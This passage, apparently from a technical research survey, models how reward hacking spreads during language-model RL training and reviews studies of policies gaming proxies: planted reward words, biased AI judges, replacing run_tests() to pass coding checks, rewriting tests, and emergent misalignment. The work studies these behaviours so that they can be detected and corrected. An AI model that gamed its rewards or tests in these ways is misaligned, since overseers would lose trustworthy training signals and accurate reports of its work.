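1. Since every model has weight 1/n, the mixture's disadvantage against the rival is the average, over the n rounds, of the deployed model's expected disadvantage on its own data.
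2. In each round, replace the expected disadvantage with the disadvantage on the data point that the developer actually observed. The algorithm chose the model before this point was drawn, so the error from the replacement has mean zero whatever happened earlier. Such errors form a martingale difference sequence, and their expected sum is zero.
3. What remains is the average disadvantage on the observed data. By the definition of regret, this is at most regret divided by n.

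A jump between the data from one model and the data from another does no harm because no step compares the two. The regret guarantee already holds against an opponent who reacts to the chosen model, which is a harder case than people or policies responding to it.

Under greedy deployment, gradient descent with suitable step sizes gives an error that shrinks like 1/√n for convex losses and almost as fast as 1/n for strongly convex losses. It is an open question whether lazy gradient descent also leads to a stable mixture for every distribution map.

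The argument extends to data that depend on every model deployed so far, as they do when a policy carries over from one refit to the next. It then guarantees that no fixed proxy would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the data that actually occurred. The guarantee doesn't cover how the data would have changed if the developers had used a fixed proxy throughout.

### All past data or only the latest

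The threshold example shows why the choice of algorithm matters. Fitting only to the latest data makes the models alternate between 0 and 1, with a loss of 1 every time. Half of the resulting data are at 0 and half at 1, so always choosing 1/2 would have given a loss of 0.25 on the same data. The equal mixture of 0 and 1 is therefore far from stable, and fitting to the latest data is not a no-regret algorithm here.

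Fitting to all past data is one, because the loss is strongly convex. Starting from 1, the models are 1, 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on, converging to 1/2. After 100 rounds, the average loss is about 0.275, which is 0.025 above that of the best fixed model. The theorem guarantees a difference of at most 0.056 at that point.

The exploit still appears in every output in one round and in none in the next. The mixture is stable because these outcomes balance on average.

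Pooling also slows the response to new data. Hardt calculates the effect for language models that train partly on text from earlier models. Suppose each new batch is half human text and half text from the current model. If every model trains only on the newest batch, its error halves each round, and about 0.1% of the initial error remains after ten rounds. If every model instead trains on all the text so far, starting from a pool the size of one batch, about 34% remains after ten rounds, and reaching 0.1% takes more than a million rounds.

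The same dilution would affect a reward model that trains on every comparison ever collected. Pooling therefore makes the loop less likely to alternate wildly, but it also slows the correction of new exploits.

### How many deployments a stable mixture needs

No-regret algorithms may have to deploy many models before the mixture is accurate enough. A follow-up paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, September 2026), reduces the number of deployments to about d log(1/ε), up to smaller logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of parameters and ε is the accuracy of the mixture, not the sensitivity of the data.

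Their method narrows the set of possible rivals with each deployment. It estimates the gradient of the loss on the data that the deployed model brings about, then discards the part of the parameter space where the loss on those data would rise. Once the remaining region is small enough, no rival can beat every deployed model by more than about ε. The developer can then calculate weights for the deployed models that make the mixture stable, without further deployments.

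Farina and Perdomo also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. They construct problems in which deploying a model gives exactly as much information as one query about an unknown convex function, so the known limits on minimising such functions apply. When ε is at most about 1/d, any method needs a number of deployments proportional to d log(1/ε) or 1/ε², whichever is smaller.

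This is discouraging for large proxies. Suppose developers refit only the last layer of a reward model, with 4,096 weights, and want an accuracy of 1/4,096. Ignoring constants, d log(1/ε) is about 34,000, and the policy would have to adapt fully after every deployment. Wolf and colleagues' loop ran for four rounds. Particular problems may be much easier than the worst case, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a stable mixture after a few refits.

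Using a stable mixture means picking one past proxy at random and training the policy against it. Some developers instead average past reward models into a single proxy. Farina and Perdomo prove that averaging the parameters of the mixtures their method finds gives a stable model when ρ is at most 1 and the loss is strongly convex. When the response jumps, the average can be unstable. In the threshold example, the average of the pooled models is slightly above 1/2, so the data are at 0 and the next refit would move the model to 0.

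All these mixture results need a convex loss. Without it, even an approximately stable mixture may not exist. Farina and Perdomo give an example in which the outcome z always equals the model's parameter θ and the loss is 1 − (z − θ)², which is highest when θ matches z. For any mixture, some fixed model then has a loss at least 1/4 lower. The guarantee doesn't cover neural reward models unless developers refit only a final linear layer.

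### Stable proxies and the true goal

A stable proxy fits the data it produces, but those data may be bad. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) distinguish stability from performative optimality, which means having the lowest loss of any model when each is judged on the data it produces. In general, neither implies the other, and in the worst cases that Farina and Perdomo cite, stable solutions have the highest loss of all. Stability is easier to check because a developer only has to refit once and see whether the model changes, while checking optimality requires knowing how the data would change under every other model.

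Even an optimal proxy can fail to serve the true goal, because the loss measures only how well the proxy fits its data. In the threshold example, the optimal penalty is 1/2, which gives a loss of 0.25, but every output then uses the exploit. A penalty of 0.51 would eliminate the exploit, but it isn't stable and has a higher loss of 0.26. Developers who wanted honest work would do better to keep the penalty at 0.51 than to follow the refitting rule.

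## How an exploit spreads within one training run

In the earlier lag examples, the policy moved fastest just after each refit. A rare exploit is unlikely to spread that way, because training can only reinforce outputs that the policy produces. A better model for this case tracks the odds of the exploit, which are the ratio of outputs that use it to outputs that don't.

### The logistic growth model

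Suppose that the proxy stays fixed and the policy chooses between the exploit and honest work. Under natural policy gradient, an idealised form of reinforcement learning, each training step multiplies the probability of each option by e^(α × reward), where α is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Researchers in online learning call this rule "multiplicative weights", as *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) notes. The rule is equivalent to adding α × reward to each option's logit, the raw score that the policy converts into a probability. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) also uses this equivalence.

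1. The rescaling affects both options equally, so it cancels out of the odds p/(1 − p). Each training step multiplies the odds by e^k, where k is α times the exploit's reward advantage over honest work.
2. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), therefore rise by k per step. If prevalence starts at p₀, then after t steps p = 1/(1 + ((1 − p₀)/p₀)e^(−kt)), which is a logistic curve.
3. Prevalence is 50% when the log-odds are zero, which happens after ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)/k steps.
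4. The log-odds are −2.197 at 10% and 2.197 at 90%, so the transition width w is 4.39/k.

An exploit's starting prevalence affects how long it takes to reach 50%, but not the width. With k = 0.23, an exploit reaches 50% after 20 steps if it starts at 1%, 30 steps if it starts at 0.1%, and 40 steps if it starts at 0.01%. The width is 19 steps in all three cases.

### A planted exploit

In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Jessica Li reports experiments that come close to these conditions. The company, which provides infrastructure for training models, planted a meaningless exploit in the reward. The reward was a weighted average of a visible score for doing the task and a hidden score, which was 1 if the response contained a particular word and 0 otherwise. The prompts never mentioned the hidden score. Measuring the exploit's prevalence requires no judgement,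 because a response either contains the word or doesn't.

Each run trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, for 100 steps on batches of 128 responses. The model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word to test the effect of starting frequency. The last two columns below show the logistic model applied to the results.

| Word | Starting frequency | Steps to 50% | Average k on the way | Steps to 50% if k were 0.23 |
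|---|---|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 | 23 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 | 25 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 0.06 | 28 |

"Forgotten" and "midnight" give nearly the same k, about 0.23, which implies a width of about 19 steps. Prime Intellect estimates that each doubling of the starting frequency above about 1% saves 3 to 5 steps, and the formula gives ln 2/k, or 3 steps. But two words are a weak test of the formula, and the three rarer words took far longer than it predicts.

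Errors in the starting frequencies probably don't explain this. All the reported frequencies are multiples of 1/640, so they probably come from 640 samples, with "ocean" in three of them, "copper" in two and "Tuesday" in one. These counts are very small, but for "ocean" to take 44 steps with k = 0.23, its true starting frequency would have to be about 0.004%, and a word that rare would almost never turn up three times in 640 samples.

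### The search phase

Prime Intellect attributes the long delays to an early "search" phase, before the policy produces the word often enough to learn from it. At the starting frequencies, a batch of 128 responses contains on average 0.6 examples of "ocean", 0.4 of "copper" and 0.2 of "Tuesday". About 55% of batches would contain no "ocean" and 82% no "Tuesday", compared with 13% for "midnight". A batch without the word provides no information about the word's reward, so the word's frequency can only drift as the policy learns other things.

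Waiting for the first example is only a small part of the delay. The average wait at these frequencies is two to six steps, but "ocean" and "copper" were 20 steps late and "Tuesday" was more than 70 steps late. The examples that did appear must also have raised the odds by less than the logistic model assumes.

One likely reason is that ordinary training doesn't follow natural policy gradient. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives the rule for plain gradient ascent, in which the update to each logit is proportional to that option's current probability. With two options, the log-odds of the exploit then rise in proportion to p(1 − p), so a rare exploit grows slowly even relative to its current probability. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) accordingly treats the constant-k equation as an idealisation that makes the mathematics tractable.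 But plain gradient ascent alone would make the effect of rarity too large. Under that rule, "midnight" should take more than four times as long as "forgotten", but the actual ratio was 1.6.

A common training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), partly offsets the disadvantage of rare behaviours. It samples a group of outputs for each prompt and computes each output's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the output's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Mroueh (2025) calculated in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that when rewards are 0 or 1, a rewarded output gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of outputs that earn the reward. This is about 10 when p is 1%, 1 at 50% and 1/3 at 90%.

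With the two effects combined, the log-odds rise at a rate proportional to √(p(1 − p)). *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) finds the same factor in the size of GRPO's gradient. The factor is about 13 times smaller at the starting frequency of "Tuesday" than at 50%. The time to 50% is now proportional to (1 − 2p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀)). With one constant fitted to the four words that reached 50%, the formula gives 9, 22, 41 and 50 steps, compared with 11, 18, 44 and 45 in the runs. The same constant gives a width of 15 steps.

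This is a rough fit to a handful of runs. It assumes that training divides rewards by their standard deviation and that one pair of logits controls the word, neither of which is certain here. It also predicts 71 steps for "Tuesday", which took more than 100. Unlucky sampling could explain the difference, and so could an error in the estimated starting frequency. The word appeared only once in 640 samples, so its true frequency could have been 0.08%, which would raise the prediction to 100 steps.

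Sampling more outputs should shorten the search. A group of G outputs provides no signal if they all earn the same 0-or-1 reward, and Mahrooghi and colleagues give the chance of this as p^G + (1 − p)^G. For the hidden score alone, with "Tuesday" at its starting frequency, that chance is 97.5% for groups of 16 and 90% for groups of 64. Deng and colleagues found that hacking began earlier in coding runs with more outputs per prompt, but also that the initial hacking rate alone doesn't determine the onset.

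The rare words' average k values are low because they include the slow start. Dividing 4.39 by them would therefore overstate the width of the transitions, giving 34 to 69 steps. As long as the growth rate depends only on the current prevalence, every run takes the same number of steps to go from 10% to 90%, wherever it began. Prime Intellect likewise describes words such as "Tuesday" as taking off along the same trajectory as common words, only later.

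### Exploits too rare to start

Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is rare enough to be safe. The experiments support this down to 0.16%, the lowest frequency tested. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, found cases where learning never started. They rewarded models only for producing an exact line from a film. A model that already produced the line about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably after a plateau of 40 steps, but a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did.

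The two models differ in more than their starting frequency, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of rarity. Clay and colleagues ran a better test with two versions of the same model. They trained one to produce the line more often and the other to avoid it almost completely, then gave both the same reward. The first version learned quickly, and the second didn't learn at all.

The result depends on the all-or-nothing reward. Clay and colleagues also found that rewarding partial progress can teach a model behaviour that it almost never produced before. An exploit that earns some reward for a near miss could therefore start from a frequency too low to measure. An exploit that earns reward only when complete, such as a rewrite of a test function that must run correctly, may stay in the search phase for the entire run. The 40-step plateau at 3.5% is a reason not to carry k from one set-up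 to another, since "midnight" started at less than half that frequency and reached 50% in 18 steps.

### The ramp and the variance peak

In its other experiments, Prime Intellect used structured tasks and planted the word "silver". A prompt might ask for a short text about exercise in exactly five sentences, in lower case and without commas. The prevalence of "silver" stayed near zero at first, then rose to about 50% over roughly 20 steps. A logistic curve with k = 0.23 takes 20 steps to rise from 1% to 50%. This agreement is encouraging because the tasks were different. However, "near zero" could also mean a starting point somewhat above or below 1%.

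The variance of the hidden score within each group of responses rose steeply during this ramp. It peaked within two steps of "takeoff", which Prime Intellect defines as the point where prevalence passes 50% and stays there. At the peak, between 34% and 58% of responses contained "silver". The variance then fell back to zero as nearly all responses came to contain it.

This peak follows largely from arithmetic. A score that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 50%. The variance is only 36% of its maximum at a prevalence of 10%, but 90% at a prevalence of 34%. The training signal about the exploit is strongest in the middle of the transition, when the samples contain many examples both with and without it. A developer who waited for the variance to peak before acting would find the exploit in about half of all outputs.

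### How task difficulty changes the speed

The same exploit can spread at very different speeds depending on how much the policy can still gain from doing the task as intended. Prime Intellect varied only how the visible score was calculated, then counted the training steps until the hidden score reached 50%.

| Visible score | What the policy could gain from the task | Steps to 50% |
|---|---|---|
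| Pass every check | almost nothing, because it nearly always failed | 38 |
| Pass the easiest check | nothing, because it always passed | 47 |
| Pass any one check | nothing, because it always passed | 51 |
| Average over all checks | gradual improvement from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | gradual improvement from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

According to Prime Intellect, the visible and hidden scores compete for a limited training signal. When the task is too easy or too hard, all responses get similar visible scores, and the hidden word accounts for most of the difference between them.

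If training divides rewards by their standard deviation, this competition can directly reduce k. Suppose the exploit adds 0.1 to the reward and appears in 10% of responses. If nothing else varies, the standard deviation is 0.03, and responses with the exploit are 3.3 standard deviations above the rest. If the visible score independently varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, the gap shrinks to about one standard deviation, although the exploit still adds 0.1.

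The slowest configuration took twice as long as the fastest to reach 50%. If a smaller k explains the whole difference, the slowest configuration's transition would also be twice as wide, and twice as many refits would fit inside it. If the search phase was longer but the rise was equally steep, developers would gain time but no extra refits during the transition. The time to 50% is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

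A correction aimed at the exploit can even speed it up. In another run, Prime Intellect added a check that penalised any word containing the letter "v", including "silver". The policy hacked more than before, probably because so many ordinary words contain a "v" that the visible score became hard to improve. An instruction not to write about metals or metallic colours also backfired, moving takeoff from step 64 to step 41. These comparisons are between individual runs, and repeated runs of the same recipe can differ considerably, so the order of the results is more informative than the exact gaps.

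### When the advantage is not constant

The logistic model assumes that the exploit earns more reward than honest work, but many proxies give both the same reward. For example, a program that passes its tests typically receives full reward whether it solves the problem or cheats. The exploit then has no reward advantage over correct answers, so the model predicts that the ratio of exploits to correct answers will stay constant.

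Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, explain how it can change anyway. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as test results.) They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer and some incorrect ones, and that the policy follows the exact gradient of the reward. Let A be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are exploits. The log-odds of q then rise at the rate

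A(1 − A)(L + qD).

L measures what Moya and colleagues call leakage. It is positive when parameter changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also tend to favour exploits over correct answers. D measures how differently the parameters affect exploits and correct answers, and is never negative.

Suppose correct answers, exploits and rejected answers each have their own logit. Then L = −1 and D = 2, so the bracket is 2q − 1. The exploits' share of accepted answers therefore grows if it is above half and shrinks if it is below half. On a task the policy almost never solves correctly, even a rare exploit can account for most accepted answers and then displace the correct ones. In a neural network, all answers share parameters, so L can be positive and the exploits' share can grow even from below half.

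The growth rate in this formula changes throughout the run. The term qD increases with q, so growth in the exploit can cause further growth. The factor A(1 − A) slows growth late in training, and growth stops once the verifier accepts nearly everything. Moya and colleagues add that L and D also change as the policy learns, so a growing exploit won't necessarily continue to grow. In the planted-word experiments, a perfect visible score did not stop the exploit, because the word earned extra reward beyond that score.

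Training curves can also have a different shape. *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) models the average reward as a damped oscillator that starts slowly because of the optimizer's momentum. The reward then closes a roughly constant fraction of the remaining gap per step, much like the lag in the earlier examples. The fitted curve explained at least 91% of the variation in training reward for three models. However, the oscillator model summarises the whole policy by its average reward, which is exact only if every option has its own logit. A rare exploit also starts slowly because there are few examples of it, not because of momentum.

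### Abrupt curves made of gradual steps

The logistic curve with k = 0.23 rises by at most 6 percentage points per step, and the √(p(1 − p)) version fitted to the planted words rises by at most 9.

An exploit whose odds grow at a constant rate can still seem to take off suddenly. With k = 0.23, an exploit that starts at 0.1% prevalence stays below 10% for the first 20 steps and then passes 90% within the next 20. Every step multiplies the odds by about 1.26, so the log-odds rise in a straight line throughout, and the steep rise in prevalence need not mean that something changed in the policy around step 20. A refit interval of T steps multiplies the odds by e^(kT). By the time prevalence reaches 10%, the log-odds have covered two-thirds of the distance from their starting value to the 50% mark.

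## Onset times and transition widths measured in language-model training

Exploits of AI judges and test suites are harder to count than a policy's uses of the word "midnight", and researchers date their onset in different ways. Most studies report when an exploit took hold, but few report how quickly it then spread.

### Known biases in an AI judge

For open-ended tasks, developers often have a second language model score the policy's answers against a written rubric. When the scores rise, it is hard to tell whether the answers have improved or the policy has found something that the judge overrates. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem with CHERRL, a training environment with a bias they add themselves. One judge scores each answer against the rubric. A second judge checks only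 for a particular feature, and answers that have it earn a bonus of 0.5. The policy trains on the total, while the researchers track the two parts separately.

They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on two sets of tasks: VerInstruct, which tests instruction following, and HealthBench, which consists of health questions. The four biases favoured particular words, a warm tone, self-praise or a fixed format. Six of the eight pairings of bias and task set led to hacking. The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, where Wang and colleagues suspect that the feature was too rare for the policy to discover in time. Hacking the self-praise bonus on VerInstruct lowered the model's score on a separate test of instruction following to 23.7, compared with 33.3 after training without any bonus.

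In CHERRL, onset is the first step at which two smoothed measures have both passed their thresholds. The measures are the average bonus over all outputs and the share of top-scoring outputs that have the feature. Wang and colleagues tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result as the onset.

| Tasks and bias | Onset (step) | Range over the 12 pairs | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
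| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio in the last column is their explanation for differences in *discoverability*, or how soon the policy finds a bias. It is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor answer does, measured over the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature tends to appear in good answers, so ordinary training reinforces both the feature and answer quality. A feature with a low ratio has to spread despite the rubric score.

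Within each set of tasks, onset came later as the odds ratio fell. This is plausible, but there were only six runs, and the ratio is unstable. For the format bias, it was 1.01 over the first 30 steps but 0.86 over the first 60. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 also moved the onset of the word bias on HealthBench from step 133 to step 70, although the odds ratio rose only from 0.79 to 0.87.

### Counting rewarded exploits

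Real judges have flaws that nobody planted, and some accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer to a maths problem. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether a measurement made before training can predict which of these flaws a policy will exploit first. They define a pattern's *exposure* as the number of outputs per training step, times the share of outputs that use the pattern, times the chance that the judge accepts it. With 256 outputs per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of outputs and is accepted 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3 rewarded outputs per step.

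The 14 patterns that Lyu and colleagues studied appeared in only 19 of 174,760 responses from the untouched policy, and control runs from a policy without added patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. They therefore fine-tuned the policy to produce the patterns at different rates before training it against seven judges. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first in all 12, while the pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six.

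Onset here means a rise of at least five percentage points at two consecutive evaluations, ten steps apart. The onset step was almost exactly inversely proportional to exposure, so doubling the exposure halved the number of steps before onset. Each pattern received between 234 and 804 rewards before onset.

Starting frequency had a weaker effect on the planted words, but much of the difference could come from the threshold. Under the √(p(1 − p)) growth rate that fitted those words, an exploit that starts at 4% reaches 50% about 2.1 times sooner than one that starts at 1%, and rises five percentage points 3.4 times sooner. A study with a low threshold will therefore find that rarity delays onset more.

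Lyu and colleagues also found that a second exploit can follow the first. In four runs with only two added patterns each, the policy exploited the more common pattern first, although the judge accepted the rarer one more often. In three of these runs, the rarer pattern had its own onset 10, 20 or 130 steps later and had replaced the first by step 300. Because GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, any pattern that the judge sometimes accepts can gain early on, when most outputs receive no reward. Once the first exploit fills the group, only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can gain. Developers who refit the proxy against the first exploit may thus have as few as ten steps before the onset of the next. In four further runs, a rule rejected one pattern from the beginning, and the policy exploited another instead.

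### How fast the exploits spread

The CHERRL runs give the best estimates of transition width. Wang and colleagues call the speed at which use of the feature rises after onset *exploitability*. In five of the six runs with hacking, use rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset. This is only a lower bound on the speed, but for two of the biases they also recorded when prevalence passed several levels.

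The word bias on HealthBench passed 20% at step 93, 40% at step 103 and 60% at step 111. These intervals of 10 and 8 steps closely match the 9.9 and 8.1 steps that a logistic model would give over the same 18 steps. If the odds grew at the same rate throughout, the full rise from 10% to 90% took about 44 steps. Refitting every 4 steps would have given developers about 11 chances to correct the proxy during that rise.

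Doubling the bonus to 1.0 did not shorten the transition; the rise from 20% to 60% took 20 steps instead of 18. This may be because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so a larger bonus makes little difference once the bonus accounts for most of the variation in reward. Reducing the bonus to 0.3 slowed the rise to 29 steps, which implies a transition width of about 71 steps. Wang and colleagues conclude that the size of the bonus barely affects the speed, but their figures support this better for the format bias than for the word bias.

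The format bias spread far more slowly. It took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% prevalence, regardless of the bonus. If the odds had kept growing at a constant rate, the full transition would have taken more than 1,100 steps, but growth was already slowing between 25% and 30%. Wang and colleagues attribute the slow spread to the difficulty of the format. When they asked the untrained policy to produce each feature, it succeeded at least 95% of the time for words, tone and self-praise but only 66% of the time for the format, so the exploit might never have reached 90%.

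This run also shows how much the definition of onset can matter. Prevalence passed 20% at step 171, but the reference onset, which also depends on the average bonus and is computed only from top-scoring outputs, came at step 301. Developers who waited for the reference onset would have lost 130 steps. That delay was tolerable here because the exploit spread slowly, but for the word bias it would have been three times as long as the whole transition.

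### One coding loophole under many training recipes

Exploits of test suites can also start from very low frequencies. *Steering RL Training*, a 2025 project on reward hacking interventions, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems whose prompts mentioned a test function called run_tests(). The model could replace the real tests by defining its own version of this function. Before training, it did so or tried to in only 0.09% of outputs, or about one output every four steps at 256 outputs per step. It discovered the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps, and by step 200 it was hacking about 79% of held-out problems.

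Deng and colleagues used the same loophole for 305 of their 325 SimHack runs. In the other 20, the policy could earn full reward by hard-coding the answers to a few visible examples. The runs covered 33 training recipes and two sizes of Qwen3, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. They wanted to predict the step at which half of the outputs would be hacks without first training the larger model.

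For each prompt, SimHack tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else, without simulating the model's parameters. It updates these probabilities as follows.

1. It samples a batch of outcomes for the prompts that the recipe schedules at that step.
2. It scores each outcome relative to the average of its group, as GRPO does.
3. From these scores it calculates two coefficients, A and b, for each prompt and behaviour. The formula for them includes learned links between prompts, so a rewarded hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on others.
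4. It changes each behaviour's logit. If Δ is the total change since the start of training and η is the learning rate, the new value is Δ + η(AΔ + b), apart from some smoothing for momentum.
5. It converts the logits back to probabilities and moves on to the next step.

When A is zero and b is constant, the logits change linearly, which gives the logistic model. When A is positive, growth speeds up as the behaviour becomes established.

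Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6B model, all with one prompt order, and used it to predict median onset for eight recipes on the 4B model. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average. When they instead predicted the median of five real runs from five others of the same recipe, the error was 23.5%. Onset can therefore vary considerably by chance between runs of the same recipe.

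The 11.3% average error slightly overstates the simulator's accuracy. Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one recipe, most likely because the typical run ended before half its outputs were hacks. Deng and colleagues assign the final step as the onset of such runs, which makes them easy to predict. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9%. Transfer between model sizes is also limited, because the target has to use the same set of problems and the simulator needs the 4B model's starting probabilities, which took about a million outputs to estimate.

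The easily predicted recipe had a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, while the others used 7 × 10⁻⁵. Cutting the learning rate by more than half seems to have delayed the typical onset past the end of training. Prompt order also had a large effect. Hacking took over relatively early when easy problems came first, possibly because this grouped the hard problems at the end, where few correct answers competed with the hacks. Compared with four standard orders, four orders that the researchers chose with the simulator's help delayed onset by 96.6% on average and gave slightly higher accuracy before onset.

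Deng and colleagues report onset times but not transition widths, so it is unclear whether the recipes that delayed hacking also slowed its rise. Their records of every training step would be enough to determine this.

### Exploits that disappear and return

Exploit prevalence does not always rise steadily. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang observed two waves of test rewriting in two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, with five random seeds for each. The first wave lasted about 10 steps and failed because the new tests contained real checks that the model's own program could not pass. The policy then mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success, until the second wave began at about step 25 and dominated the rest of the 200-step run.

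Developers who refit the proxy at step 20 would have found few attempts to rewrite the tests and could easily have concluded that the problem had gone. If they trained the new proxy only on recent outputs, it would also have had few examples of the behaviour to learn from just before the behaviour returned. Samples from step 5 would have been more useful because they contained many attempts. But a proxy that learned to reject those early rewrites might not have detected the later ones, which looked different.

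Wu and Tang argue that the policy returned to hacking because honest solutions earned so little reward. To test this, they limited the number of correct answers that could contribute to each update. The tighter the limit, the sooner hacking returned. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and hacking never took over, but the weaker Llama model still returned to hacking. The length of the quiet period therefore varies with the training conditions, so developers could not build it into a refit schedule as a fixed delay.

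A successful exploit can disappear temporarily. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained open models on programming tasks with three known loopholes. In several long runs, the policy learned to hack, its reward then collapsed to near zero, and it later learned to hack again, more robustly. The researchers have no explanation for this, and it could be a fault in the training method. Whatever the cause, low prevalence at one refit is weak evidence that an exploit is permanently gone.

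### Wider misbehaviour

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute wanted to reproduce a result from Anthropic. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models which learned to hack Anthropic's production coding environments then misbehaved on unrelated tests. If this happens generally, an exploit that takes over between two refits could both waste training and lead the policy to learn other bad behaviors that a correction aimed at the exploit would not address.

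Most of the models in the reproduction learned to hack, especially when the prompt described the loopholes, even though it also forbade using them. However, they did not consistently misbehave more broadly. In one of the worst runs, a 7-billion-parameter model called Olmo misbehaved in an average of 12.8% of cases across the tests, but much of this came from a single test, on which the rate was 65%. Two models had also become more misaligned after training on synthetic documents about the hacks, before reinforcement learning began, so hacking during reinforcement learning cannot explain that part of the effect.

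It is also uncertain whether the wider misbehaviour usually begins with the first successful hacks or only after the exploit has become dominant. Golechha and colleagues measured misbehaviour at every checkpoint in only one run, which is too little evidence to settle the timing. In the other runs, they tested a checkpoint from just after hacking had peaked.

### Finding the onset in training logs

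CHERRL's known onsets can also be used to test automatic detectors. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores in the training logs, but not the hidden bonus, and can run its own analyses. In a typical successful search, the agent compares outputs from early and late in training, guesses what the exploit is, measures how often it appears at various steps, and narrows down when it took hold.

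The best version found hacking in all six runs. Its estimate of the onset was within 7 steps of the reference in four runs, 16 steps off in another, and 82 steps off in the slow format run. It cost about five cents per run. Two simpler monitors, which examined the model's reasoning at 16 evenly spaced steps, missed the hacking in three runs.

An error of 7 steps is small compared with a transition of 44 steps. However, the agent had complete logs, so it could use late outputs, where the exploit was obvious, to work out what to look for in earlier ones. During a live run, those late outputs would not exist yet. The result shows that an agent can date an exploit afterwards. Noticing one in time for a refit, as early-warning probes try to do, is harder.

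### Onset and width by study

Only two of the CHERRL exploits have recorded rise times, and their estimated widths differ by a factor of more than 25, although the policy and bonus size were the same. The widths in the table are estimated from fitted curves or partial rises, and the onsets are not directly comparable because the thresholds differ.

| Study and exploit | Definition of onset | Onset (steps) | Transition width (steps) |
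|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect, planted words | 50% prevalence | 11 to over 100 | about 15 to 19 |
| Wang and colleagues, words on HealthBench | bonus and prevalence thresholds | 91 | about 44 |
| Wang and colleagues, format on VerInstruct | bonus and prevalence thresholds | 301 | over 1,100, if it ever reached 90% |
| Wang and colleagues, other four exploits | bonus and prevalence thresholds | 68 to 478 | not reported |
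| Lyu and colleagues, flaws in AI judges | rise of 5 points at two evaluations | inversely proportional to exposure | not reported |
| *Steering RL Training*, replaced tests | discovery, with no stated threshold | about 80 to 100 | not reported |
| Deng and colleagues, replaced tests and hard-coded answers | 50% prevalence | varies with the recipe | not reported |
| *From Rebound to Remedy*, rewritten tests | lasting return, with no stated threshold | about 25 | not reported |
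| Golechha and colleagues, three coding loopholes | none stated | not reported | not reported |

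## How far behaviour can move between two refits

Within one training run, refitting more often limits how far behaviour moves between corrections, even when the policy's best response to the proxy jumps. The limit depends on the refit interval T relative to the transition width w, so developers can measure w and use it to set the refit schedule.

### The largest rise in one interval

In the logistic growth model, the log-odds of an exploit rise by k per step, which determines how much its prevalence can rise between two refits.

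1. An interval of T steps adds kT to the log-odds. If they start at L, prevalence rises from σ(L) to σ(L + kT), where σ is the logistic function.
2. Prevalence grows fastest at 50%, and the curve is symmetric around that point. The rise is therefore largest when the log-odds go from −kT/2 to kT/2.
3. That rise is σ(kT/2) − σ(−kT/2), which equals tanh(kT/4). Since w = 4 ln 3/k, it also equals tanh(ln 3 × T/w).

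The function tanh is nearly linear for small values and levels off at 1. The last column of the table gives the exploit's prevalence at the next refit if it was 10% at the previous one and nobody corrected the exploit.

| Refit interval T | Steps if w = 20 | Largest rise in prevalence | Prevalence one interval after 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| w/20 | 1 | 0.05 | 12% |
| w/10 | 2 | 0.11 | 15% |
| w/4 | 5 | 0.27 | 25% |
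| w/2 | 10 | 0.50 | 50% |
| w | 20 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 2w | 40 | 0.98 | 99.9% |

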